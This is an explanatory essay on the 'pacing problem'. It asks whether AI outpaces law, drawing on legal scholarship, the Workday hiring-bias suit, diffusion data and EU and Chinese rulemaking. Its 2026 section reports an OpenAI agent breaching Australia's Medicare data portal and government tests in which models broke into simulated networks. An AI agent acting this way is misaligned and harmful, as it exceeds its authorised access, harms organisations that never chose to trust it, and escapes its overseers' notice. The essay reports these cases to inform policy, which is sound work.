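# Does AI outpace law, or is the "pacing problem" overstated?

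## What is the pacing problem, and what does it mean for law to lag?

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can respond. The complaint is much older than computers. By 1858 American lawyers had two treatises on the legal problems peculiar to railroads, and in 1970 an Australian judge described law as "marching with medicine but in the rear and limping a little." The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses collected both examples in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), though she doubts that a race is the right metaphor. The best-known case for the claim is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), in which Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, the directors of the Pacing Project at Arizona State University, brought lawyers, ethicists and technologists together to ask how oversight might catch up.

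With AI, the claim that law lags has become an argument about which tools to use. Hard law means statutes, regulations and court rulings that the state can enforce. Soft law means guidelines, standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that government does not directly enforce. If hard law will always be late, soft law starts to look like the realistic choice, because a company or a standards body can rewrite it in months. Gary Marchant has argued for soft law in later work. If hard law is late only because legislators have put off the job, the gap is a reason to legislate. If the gap is smaller than it looks, neither conclusion follows.

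People often confuse the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, and hard to change later, when the effects are clear but firms and users depend on it. Even a parliament that could pass a statute overnight would face this dilemma, because its members would not know which statute to pass. Some delay lets lawmakers learn what a technology does, so speed alone cannot fix every case in which law seems late.

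### Marchant's argument

In the volume he edited with colleagues, Marchant argues that legislators write laws for a world they assume will not change, and that the institutions that might correct those laws are slowing down.

His textbook case of the static assumption is the US Clean Air Act. States had repeatedly failed to meet the national limit on ozone, so in 1990 Congress set increasingly heavy mandatory requirements. A state's obligations depended on how far its air exceeded the existing limit, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, and on how long it needed to comply. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed the limit's strictness and moved to an eight-hour average. The 1990 requirements were defined by one-hour readings and could not sensibly be applied to the new limit, so a good deal of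 litigation and rewriting followed. The case is a better example of careless drafting than of technology outrunning law, because what changed was the agency's view of safe air, on a schedule Congress had set.

The other half of the argument is that legislatures, agencies and courts are slow. Legislatures can take up only a few issues in a session and often act only after a crisis. Marchant noted that every US environmental statute was past the date Congress had set for renewing it. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before they issue a rule, partly so that it survives challenges in court. Administrative lawyers call this ossification. Courts follow precedent by design, and a single case can take years.

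The Delaney Clause, a 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, involved all of these institutions. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most food contained traces of some of them. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, judges ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not act until 1996. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the federal appeals court in Washington complained in 2001 that it was judging conduct six years old, a long time in the computer industry. Yet the court used a statute from 1890 to uphold the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. The old law still fit the case, but the judgment came late.

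Most of Marchant's evidence consists of telling examples and many quotations from experts in nanotechnology, genetics and computing who agree that law is behind. He called the examples anecdotal and acknowledged that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has ossified. He did not count the statutes that aged well, so the examples don't show how common failure is. His figures for the speed of technology (transistors on a chip, the cost of reading DNA, patent applications) measure technical output, and doubling the number of transistors raises no legal question until somebody does something new with them. He also accepted that delay is sometimes wise, because early rules can lock in an inferior technology.

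His remedies are mostly reforms to hard law. They include faster rulemaking procedures, single-issue statutes, specialized technology courts, sunset clauses under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, mandatory periodic reviews, and independent commissions that can decide without waiting for a legislature. He also suggests adaptive management, in which regulators keep adjusting policy in response to feedback, and principles-based regulation, which states the conduct expected and leaves firms to work out the details. Only self-regulation under an agency's supervision comes close to soft law. He acknowledged that these remedies have drawbacks. California reviewed its 1990 zero-emission vehicle mandate every two years, which let regulators adjust to what carmakers could build but also brought repeated delays, instability and strategic behavior by the industry.

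### What would count as keeping up?

Bennett Moses objects that people who say law must keep up with technology rarely explain what that would involve. The metaphor treats the two as runners at measurable points on the same track, and she found nothing in the literature to justify it. Many inventions require no legal response; her example is the electric can opener. Technologies create work for lawyers when they let people do something new, or do an old thing in a new way. Even then, existing law usually covers the new conduct. She illustrates this with Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

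She describes four kinds of problem rather than a single gap. Her examples come from railroads, in vitro fertilization and the early internet, but AI has examples of all four.

Sometimes a technology creates a need for special rules to restrict it, encourage it or coordinate its use. Colorado's legislators, for example, wrote a law requiring employers that deploy high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, as HR Dive (2026) described it before it was due to take effect. The EU AI Act is a far broader set of rules.

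Sometimes people cannot tell how the law applies because new conduct does not fit the existing categories. US law, for example, forbids discrimination by employers and employment agencies, but it is unclear whether a company that sells software for screening applicants counts as either.

A rule may also cover too much or too little once conditions change. A rule that requires accident victims to prove someone was careless works when a driver runs a red light. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson imagines an automated truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its neural network mistakes the stopped cars for scenery. No one may be able to identify a careless decision behind the crash, so the rule may fail to protect people it should cover.

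A rule may also become obsolete when the reason for it disappears. For example, requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel makes sense only while cars have human drivers.

Distinguishing these problems matters because they call for different remedies. A need for special rules points to a new statute or regulation. But a court can settle an uncertainty, an agency can often adjust a rule that covers too little, and an obsolete rule may do no harm if the conduct it governed no longer occurs. Marchant cites the four categories as a list of what goes wrong when law falls behind. He and Bennett Moses largely agree about these problems but disagree about whether pace explains them.

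Still, she acknowledges that the race metaphor contains an important insight, because technological change does create legal problems and faster change makes a method for handling them more urgent. She also explains why these problems are worse than the ordinary vagueness of legal language. A careful drafter can reduce vagueness by defining terms, but no drafter in 1800 could have known that "mother" would need a definition, because nobody foresaw that one woman might carry another's genetic child. "Technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids naming particular devices, therefore cannot make a statute future-proof.

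Bennett Moses relied on expert agencies, judges who interpret rules according to their purpose, and law reform bodies that watch for problems. She expected agencies to clear up uncertainty quickly because the Chevron doctrine then required US courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an agency can still publish its reading of an old statute but can no longer expect a court to be bound by it.

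### The claim that existing law already covers AI

If most new conduct falls under some existing rule, perhaps AI does too. Four US regulators took that position in April 2023, declaring in a joint statement that their existing powers applied to automated systems as they did to any other business practice. The four were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission.

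The statement told companies how four agencies meant to enforce existing law, and on discrimination it is now a poor guide. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Under that theory, a practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. It is the obvious theory to use against an algorithm, which has no intentions to prove. The order could not repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them, but a president can quickly change how willing the government is to enforce a law without changing what the law covers.

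Dickinson (2026) goes further than the regulators. He thinks that existing law can deal with most harms from AI and that legislators should usually leave it alone. He argues that general rules govern what people do to one another, whatever tool they use. Liability for defamation depends on whether somebody published a false and damaging statement and was at fault in doing so, and has never required that a human compose the words. He cites a Georgia libel case over a phone book that printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." By the same reasoning, a chatbot's maker is liable if a defective design produced the libel, or if the company learns of the libel and keeps publishing it. For driverless cars, courts can choose among negligence, strict liability (which needs no proof of fault) and an old doctrine under which they presume carelessness if that kind of accident rarely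 happens without it.

He expects worse from new statutes, because legislators cannot know where a technology is heading and the largest firms have the most influence over the text. He cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning. Congress passed it in 1986 with hackers in mind and extended it in 1996 to practically any machine on the internet. Employers and prosecutors later used it against people who had broken workplace computer policies, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021.

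Dickinson cites Marchant and accepts that legislators and agencies are slow, so he is not denying the pacing problem. He concludes that they should therefore do less, and that courts should apply general principles case by case. His argument works only if courts do better than the other institutions, but Marchant lists courts among the slow ones. Relying on courts also means waiting for somebody to be hurt. That is tolerable for a libel that a judgment can put right, but much less so for harm that is irreversible or spread so thinly that nobody sues. Dickinson admits that some people injured by AI systems will be unable to prove fault, and he suggests private insurance as the more efficient answer for them.

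### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit over hiring software gives some idea of how well old law works in practice. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that compare applicants with job postings. Derek Mobley says that employers using its tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, none of which was written with algorithms in mind.

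The court dismissed his first complaint because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. He tried again, arguing that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and the EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the agent theory go ahead, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reported. How the law applied to Workday was uncertain in Bennett Moses's sense, and a judge resolved that uncertainty without a new statute, at least for the early stages of the case. The result supports the argument that existing law applies to AI. It gives less support to Dickinson's preference for courts over legislatures, since the judge was applying broad statutes that Congress had passed.

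How long did it take? Charap and Houri (2023), who summarize the court record, date the complaint to February 21, 2023.

| Date | Step | Years since complaint |
|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2024 | Court dismisses first complaint, with permission to amend | 0.9 |
| July 12, 2024 | Court allows claim that Workday acted as employers' agent | 1.4 |
| May 16, 2025 | Court provisionally lets applicants join the age claim as a group | 2.2 |
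| December 2, 2025 | Court approves plan for notifying those applicants | 2.8 |
| March 6, 2026 | Court holds that applicants can bring disparate-impact age claims | 3.0 |
| June 22, 2026 | Court lets claims under California law proceed | 3.3 |
| March 9, 2027 | Hearing due on whether the group claims can continue | 4.0 |

Marchant's point about slow courts holds here, but AI does not account for all of the delay. The March 2026 ruling depended on whether the age statute protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact. HR Dive noted that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that it does not protect applicants. Judge Lin held that it does, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing reading persuasive. The same dispute could have arisen over a paper application form. The California claims involved the technology more directly.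 The judge let them proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

Most of what matters to the applicants is still undecided. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact the employers' agent. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin, has not ruled on the age question, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal it early. By September the plaintiffs were seeking class-action status, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a report by Columbus' BIN 1230.

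Workday answered on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. The company opposes classes that it says could include millions of applicants, and it wants the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that employers made the hiring decisions, that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contain no ages. Judge Lin has not yet ruled on these arguments. If she accepts them, many applicants may have to pursue their claims one at a time, under statutes that everyone agrees are still in force.

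## Which speed matters for law, that of AI's abilities or that of its spread?

Workday's tools ended up in court because employers had bought them and used them on real applicants. However capable a model is, it can't reject applicants until someone uses it. Legislators who hear that AI improves every few months therefore need to know whether law must keep up with those improvements or only with the slower pace at which people and firms adopt AI.

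Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the speed of AI's spread matters more, and that it is the slower of the two. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society.

### Why there might be time to adapt

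Narayanan and Kapoor's essay divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which sometimes forces firms to reorganize and legislators to change the law. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan gave an AI code editor as an example of a product and people building simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

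Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can put a new model online for everybody in a day, but users still have to change their habits and learn where it fails. Where mistakes are serious, developers also have to learn slowly from real-world use. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious trials. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and harms come mostly from deploying it rather than developing it. They therefore expect its effects to arrive only as fast as the slow stages allow, which would give institutions time to adapt.

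"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as a historical example of slow spread. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For AI, the paper cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

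Uptake is slower still where errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. The failure of one newer tool helps explain the caution. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a system to predict sepsis whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The system looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

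Law is part of the reason for this slowness. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, and more recently the EU AI Act, with enforcing limits. But if regulation is slowing AI's spread in hospitals, then law was in place there before AI, and the slow spread is no reason to expect the same in unregulated fields.

They think regulators can catch up when AI does reach a risky field before the rules do. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far. Acting afterwards was good enough because most of the losses reversed the same day, so the example is weak evidence that regulators can catch up when harms cannot be reversed.

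Which speed matters also depends on what a law regulates. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, and a law about use can keep pace with AI's spread, whereas a law about models has to keep pace with advances in its abilities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, as Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had the bill become law, its central definition would have been nearly obsolete within a year, even though few firms had yet changed how they worked.

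### How far AI had spread by mid-2026

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. They later estimated that workers used generative AI in 1% to 5% of work hours in late 2024, and they have since repeated the survey. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) give newer results.

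| US measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 45% | 62% | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% | Equitable Growth |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

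The 2026 figure for work hours is not directly comparable with the one in the 2025 essay, because the newer series starts above the essay's range. Within that series, the share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about half in under two years. That is fast for an economy, but people still work more than nine tenths of their hours without AI.

AI use is also uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly, while 9% account for more than half of the hours saved. Equitable Growth reports that 87% of computer and information research scientists use it, but only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants do. A common measure of exposure to AI had predicted 61% for the secretaries and assistants. Sensitive records seem to slow uptake, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

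These surveys support the essay's claims about jobs and productivity. They are weaker evidence about safety, partly because they count workers' hours and may miss what an AI agent does while its user does something else. More importantly, some harms do not grow with average hours. A few hundred people could do serious harm with a powerful hacking tool and barely change the results of a labor survey.

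### Resilience as an answer to the pacing problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the pacing problem exists even if AI spreads no faster than it does now, and they cite social media as an example of slow regulation. Their answer comes from Marchant himself and his co-author Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyze risks in advance, take precautions against risks they cannot yet measure, impose liability for harm afterwards, or build resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

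Resilience measures suit a technology nobody can predict, because many of them work whatever the next model does. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. To guard against biological attacks, they would rather screen orders for dangerous materials than try to make every model refuse dangerous questions.

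In a second essay, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they make clear that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. This seriously limits how much slow adoption can reassure lawmakers. A hospital has to buy, test and approve a new AI tool before defending itself with it, while a criminal can use the same tool to attack the hospital the day it comes out.

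Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts much of their economic case, noting that US growth was average and unemployment was under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he disagrees with them about the danger. By their account, he argues that AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, develops risky abilities that even its makers did not foresee, so government may have to stop companies from releasing some products.

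Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions do more harm than they seem to and achieve less. They burden toolmakers rather than wrongdoers, and they often rely on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep its restrictions effective, a government would have to add more and more of them, perhaps including a ban on models that anyone can download. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They see some value in testing models before release, because it gives defenders a head start.

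The reply is persuasive about permanent restrictions, but resilience has a pacing problem too. Someone has to fund security for schools, power grids and small hospitals, and get agencies to share warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at such ordinary policymaking, which they blame on decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. Legislators pursuing resilience don't have to predict the next model, but they still have to act. And if restrictions provide only a few months' delay, defenders have only that long to prepare.

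In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They value institutions as a source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defense.

### The argument that time is short

Many people in the AI industry doubt that institutions have decades. Thompson quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60% chance by 2028 of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. According to the newsletter *6/4*, Anthropic has also said that slowing development to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Safety advocates conclude that law cannot wait decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, treats developing proper governance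 as extremely urgent.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, is skeptical of these warnings. The paper describes how safety fears took over the policy debate that September, after a security incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha counts at least one such wave of fear a year since 2023 and thinks talk of superintelligence diverts lawmakers from more useful work. The repeated warnings are a reason to be cautious about the predicted dates, but they don't show that the underlying worry is mistaken.

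In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. Narayanan (2026) qualified this in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still does not believe that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But his disagreement with Clark now depends heavily on whether AI research speeds itself up, which surveys of office workers cannot settle.

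Lawmakers have to decide how to regulate AI before its risks are well understood. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts last updated in 2026, calls this the evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act on weak evidence, their rules may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late to prevent the damage. The Collingridge dilemma concerns technologies that become hard to change, while the evidence dilemma concerns harm that occurs before there is proof of the risk. Slow diffusion eases the evidence dilemma for harms that build up with use, such as biased hiring, because evidence builds up too, but it does little for an ability that is dangerous the first time someone misuses it.

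### Two tests from 2026

Cyberattack is the clearest case of such an ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

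That took less than eight months. A regulator who based a hospital security standard on what AI attackers could do in the spring would have needed to rethink it by winter. For this kind of law, the speed that matters is that of AI's abilities.

The results do not show that real networks are being breached at the same rate. The models ran with their safeguards off, faced no active defenders, and had extra starting access because of a setup error. The low price also helps defenders, who can attack their own systems to find holes, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But slow diffusion hurts defenders here, because finding a hole costs $168 only for an organization that already has the model and somebody who can run it, and fixing the hole takes longer than finding it.

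The other test involved actual harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

The small damage fits the view that societies can absorb many AI failures. The way the breach happened fits less well with the 2025 essay, which expects systems to prove themselves in minor tasks before organizations trust them with important ones, because a breach can harm an organization that never chose to trust the system. A faster parliament could not have responded during the three months of silence, since the government had not heard about the incident. Prompt reporting would have helped, and lawmakers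 can require it without predicting what the next agent will do.

### Waiting for information, or preparing to act

Economics offers a respectable argument for waiting. If a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. The size of that value depends on what happens in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs 20 and prevents all the harm from a new AI ability, which has a 0.3 probability of being harmful. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether it needs the rule, but any harm during the delay costs H.

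Acting now costs 20 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing with probability 0.7 and H + 20 with probability 0.3, so its expected cost is 0.3 × (H + 20). Waiting is therefore better only if H is below about 47. Its expected cost is 9 if H is 10, which is clearly better than acting now, and 36 if H is 100, which is clearly worse.

The result also depends on the probability of harm. If it is 0.1, waiting makes sense for any H below 180, but at 0.5 the limit drops to 20. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities for AI catastrophes at all, because no comparable past events exist from which to estimate them. If they are right, a legislator can use the arithmetic to see what the two sides disagree about, but not to decide which side is right.

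Winter and Bullock would also avoid heavy regulation for now, but they don't think a government keeps its options open by doing nothing. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have no good options left. They want governments to start at once by requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers and expanding government testing.

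In the example, preparation reduces H. Suppose H is 100, and spending 5 in advance lets the government respond quickly enough to cut it to 25. Preparing and then waiting costs 5 + 0.3 × (25 + 20), or 18.5, which is less than passing the rule immediately (20) or waiting unprepared (36). But if preparation cut H only to 50, the total would be 26, and the government should pass the rule now.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. Their conclusion follows only if there is a real chance that AI will, within ten years, transform society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, an assumption they state openly but do not defend. Officials may also use new powers badly, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that government control over what people may build and publish would expand permanently. The more modest parts of the program have wider support. In *Common ground between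 AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) brought together people who expect superintelligence soon and people who do not, and both groups favored transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to track AI's progress.

Even preparation that takes little effort can be hard to keep in place. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that build the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

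## How fast have lawmakers moved on AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. China's rules for services like it took effect less than nine months later. In the EU, the first duties specific to developers of the models behind these services took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The US Congress still has not passed a law regulating those models, although some states have.

| Law | Adopted | Months after ChatGPT | Main duties apply | Months after ChatGPT |
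|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | July 10, 2023 | 7 | August 15, 2023 | 8 |
| Colorado's first AI Act | May 17, 2024 | 18 | Never | n/a |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | June 13, 2024 | 18 | August 2, 2025 | 32 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | June 13, 2024 | 18 | December 2, 2027 | 60 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, on sexual deepfakes | May 19, 2025 | 30 | May 19, 2026 | 42 |
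| California's SB 53, on the most advanced models | September 29, 2025 | 34 | January 1, 2026 | 37 |
| Colorado's replacement law | May 14, 2026 | 41 | January 1, 2027 | 49 |

The table leaves out how governments used existing laws. Italy's data protection authority acted sooner than any legislature. On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing EU privacy law. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it within a month, after adding privacy notices and controls. The dates also don't show how much a law requires. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, has no penalties.

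### The EU rewrites its draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme because the model behind it can do anything from ranking job applicants to writing poems, and the draft set no duties for a model without a particular purpose.

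*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" to deal with generative models, though national governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021. On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they adopted a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI but left the details for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament proposed firmer duties in June 2023, and by December negotiators had agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

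Developers of these models must document how they work, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026.

Technology overtook the 2021 draft, but legislators adapted it within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Part of the wait that followed was deliberate, to give companies a year to prepare.

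### The EU postpones the high-risk duties

The Act's high-risk duties cover uses that it lists, such as hiring, and AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses on August 2, 2026, and to the products a year later.

The Commission proposed a delay on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). National governments gave final approval on June 29, 2026, as the law firm Garrigues notes in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The deadline is now December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. An employer in Europe using software like Workday's will therefore come under these duties more than six and a half years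 after the Commission proposed them.

The official reasons, given in the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that should have enforced the rules. The standards matter because the Act states its requirements broadly. For instance, a seller of hiring software must make it suitably accurate, and relies on a standard to find out how to demonstrate that. Hard law was therefore waiting for the standards, which are soft law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025.

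Industry pressure also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Late standards do not explain all the changes that benefited businesses. The AI Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Under the amended version, companies need only take measures to support that understanding, and the European Union cited the burden on smaller firms as a reason. Legislators also moved AI in machinery from the main rules for high-risk AI to the separate law on machinery safety.

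The recitals cite new technology as a reason for another change in the same regulation, but not for the postponement. That change bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The original Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, while the amendment took eight. EU institutions can evidently add or postpone rules quickly when they agree and face a deadline.

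The postponement will have a lasting effect on some products. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A later start date means more systems qualify for this exemption.

Other duties started on time. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the Act's transparency rules, which include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, generally apply from August 2, 2026. Companies whose image and text generators were already on sale had four more months to start marking their output as artificial.

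### China's eight months

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023 and accepted comments until May 10. Seven agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, on July 10. It took effect on August 15, and Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public on August 31.

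China moved this fast partly because the measures are an agency rule rather than a statute, so ministries could issue them without a vote by the National People's Congress or its standing committee. The regulators also had earlier rules to build on. They had required companies to register certain recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Their rules on "deep synthesis," dated five days before ChatGPT's release, covered software that generates text or answers questions, and took effect in January 2023. On a strict count, then, China had binding rules for chatbots within six weeks of ChatGPT's release. The 2023 measures extended the existing registry and security review procedure.

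They softened the text considerably between April and July:

- The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version asks them to take effective steps to improve it.
- Under the draft, a company whose model produced forbidden content had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again. The final version has no such deadline.
- The regulators dropped a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $14,500, and relied on penalties in existing laws.
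- They exempted organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

The consultation was therefore more than a formality. Businesses had a month to respond, which is not unusually short, since US agencies often allow 30 to 60 days. The greater drawback is that a Chinese court cannot strike down a ministry's rule, so a company or citizen who thinks the measures go too far has no equivalent of xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, described below. The measures also regulate political speech. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

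China has also been slow to pass AI statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025, and China still has no such law. In October 2025 legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, taking effect in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The contrast with the Interim Measures suggests that the speed of lawmaking depends at least as much on the type of legal instrument as on the country.

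### Congress and the states

At the end of 2025, Steptoe's tracker (2025) listed one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them when victims complain. That year's defense bill also included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Neither law regulates how companies build or release models.

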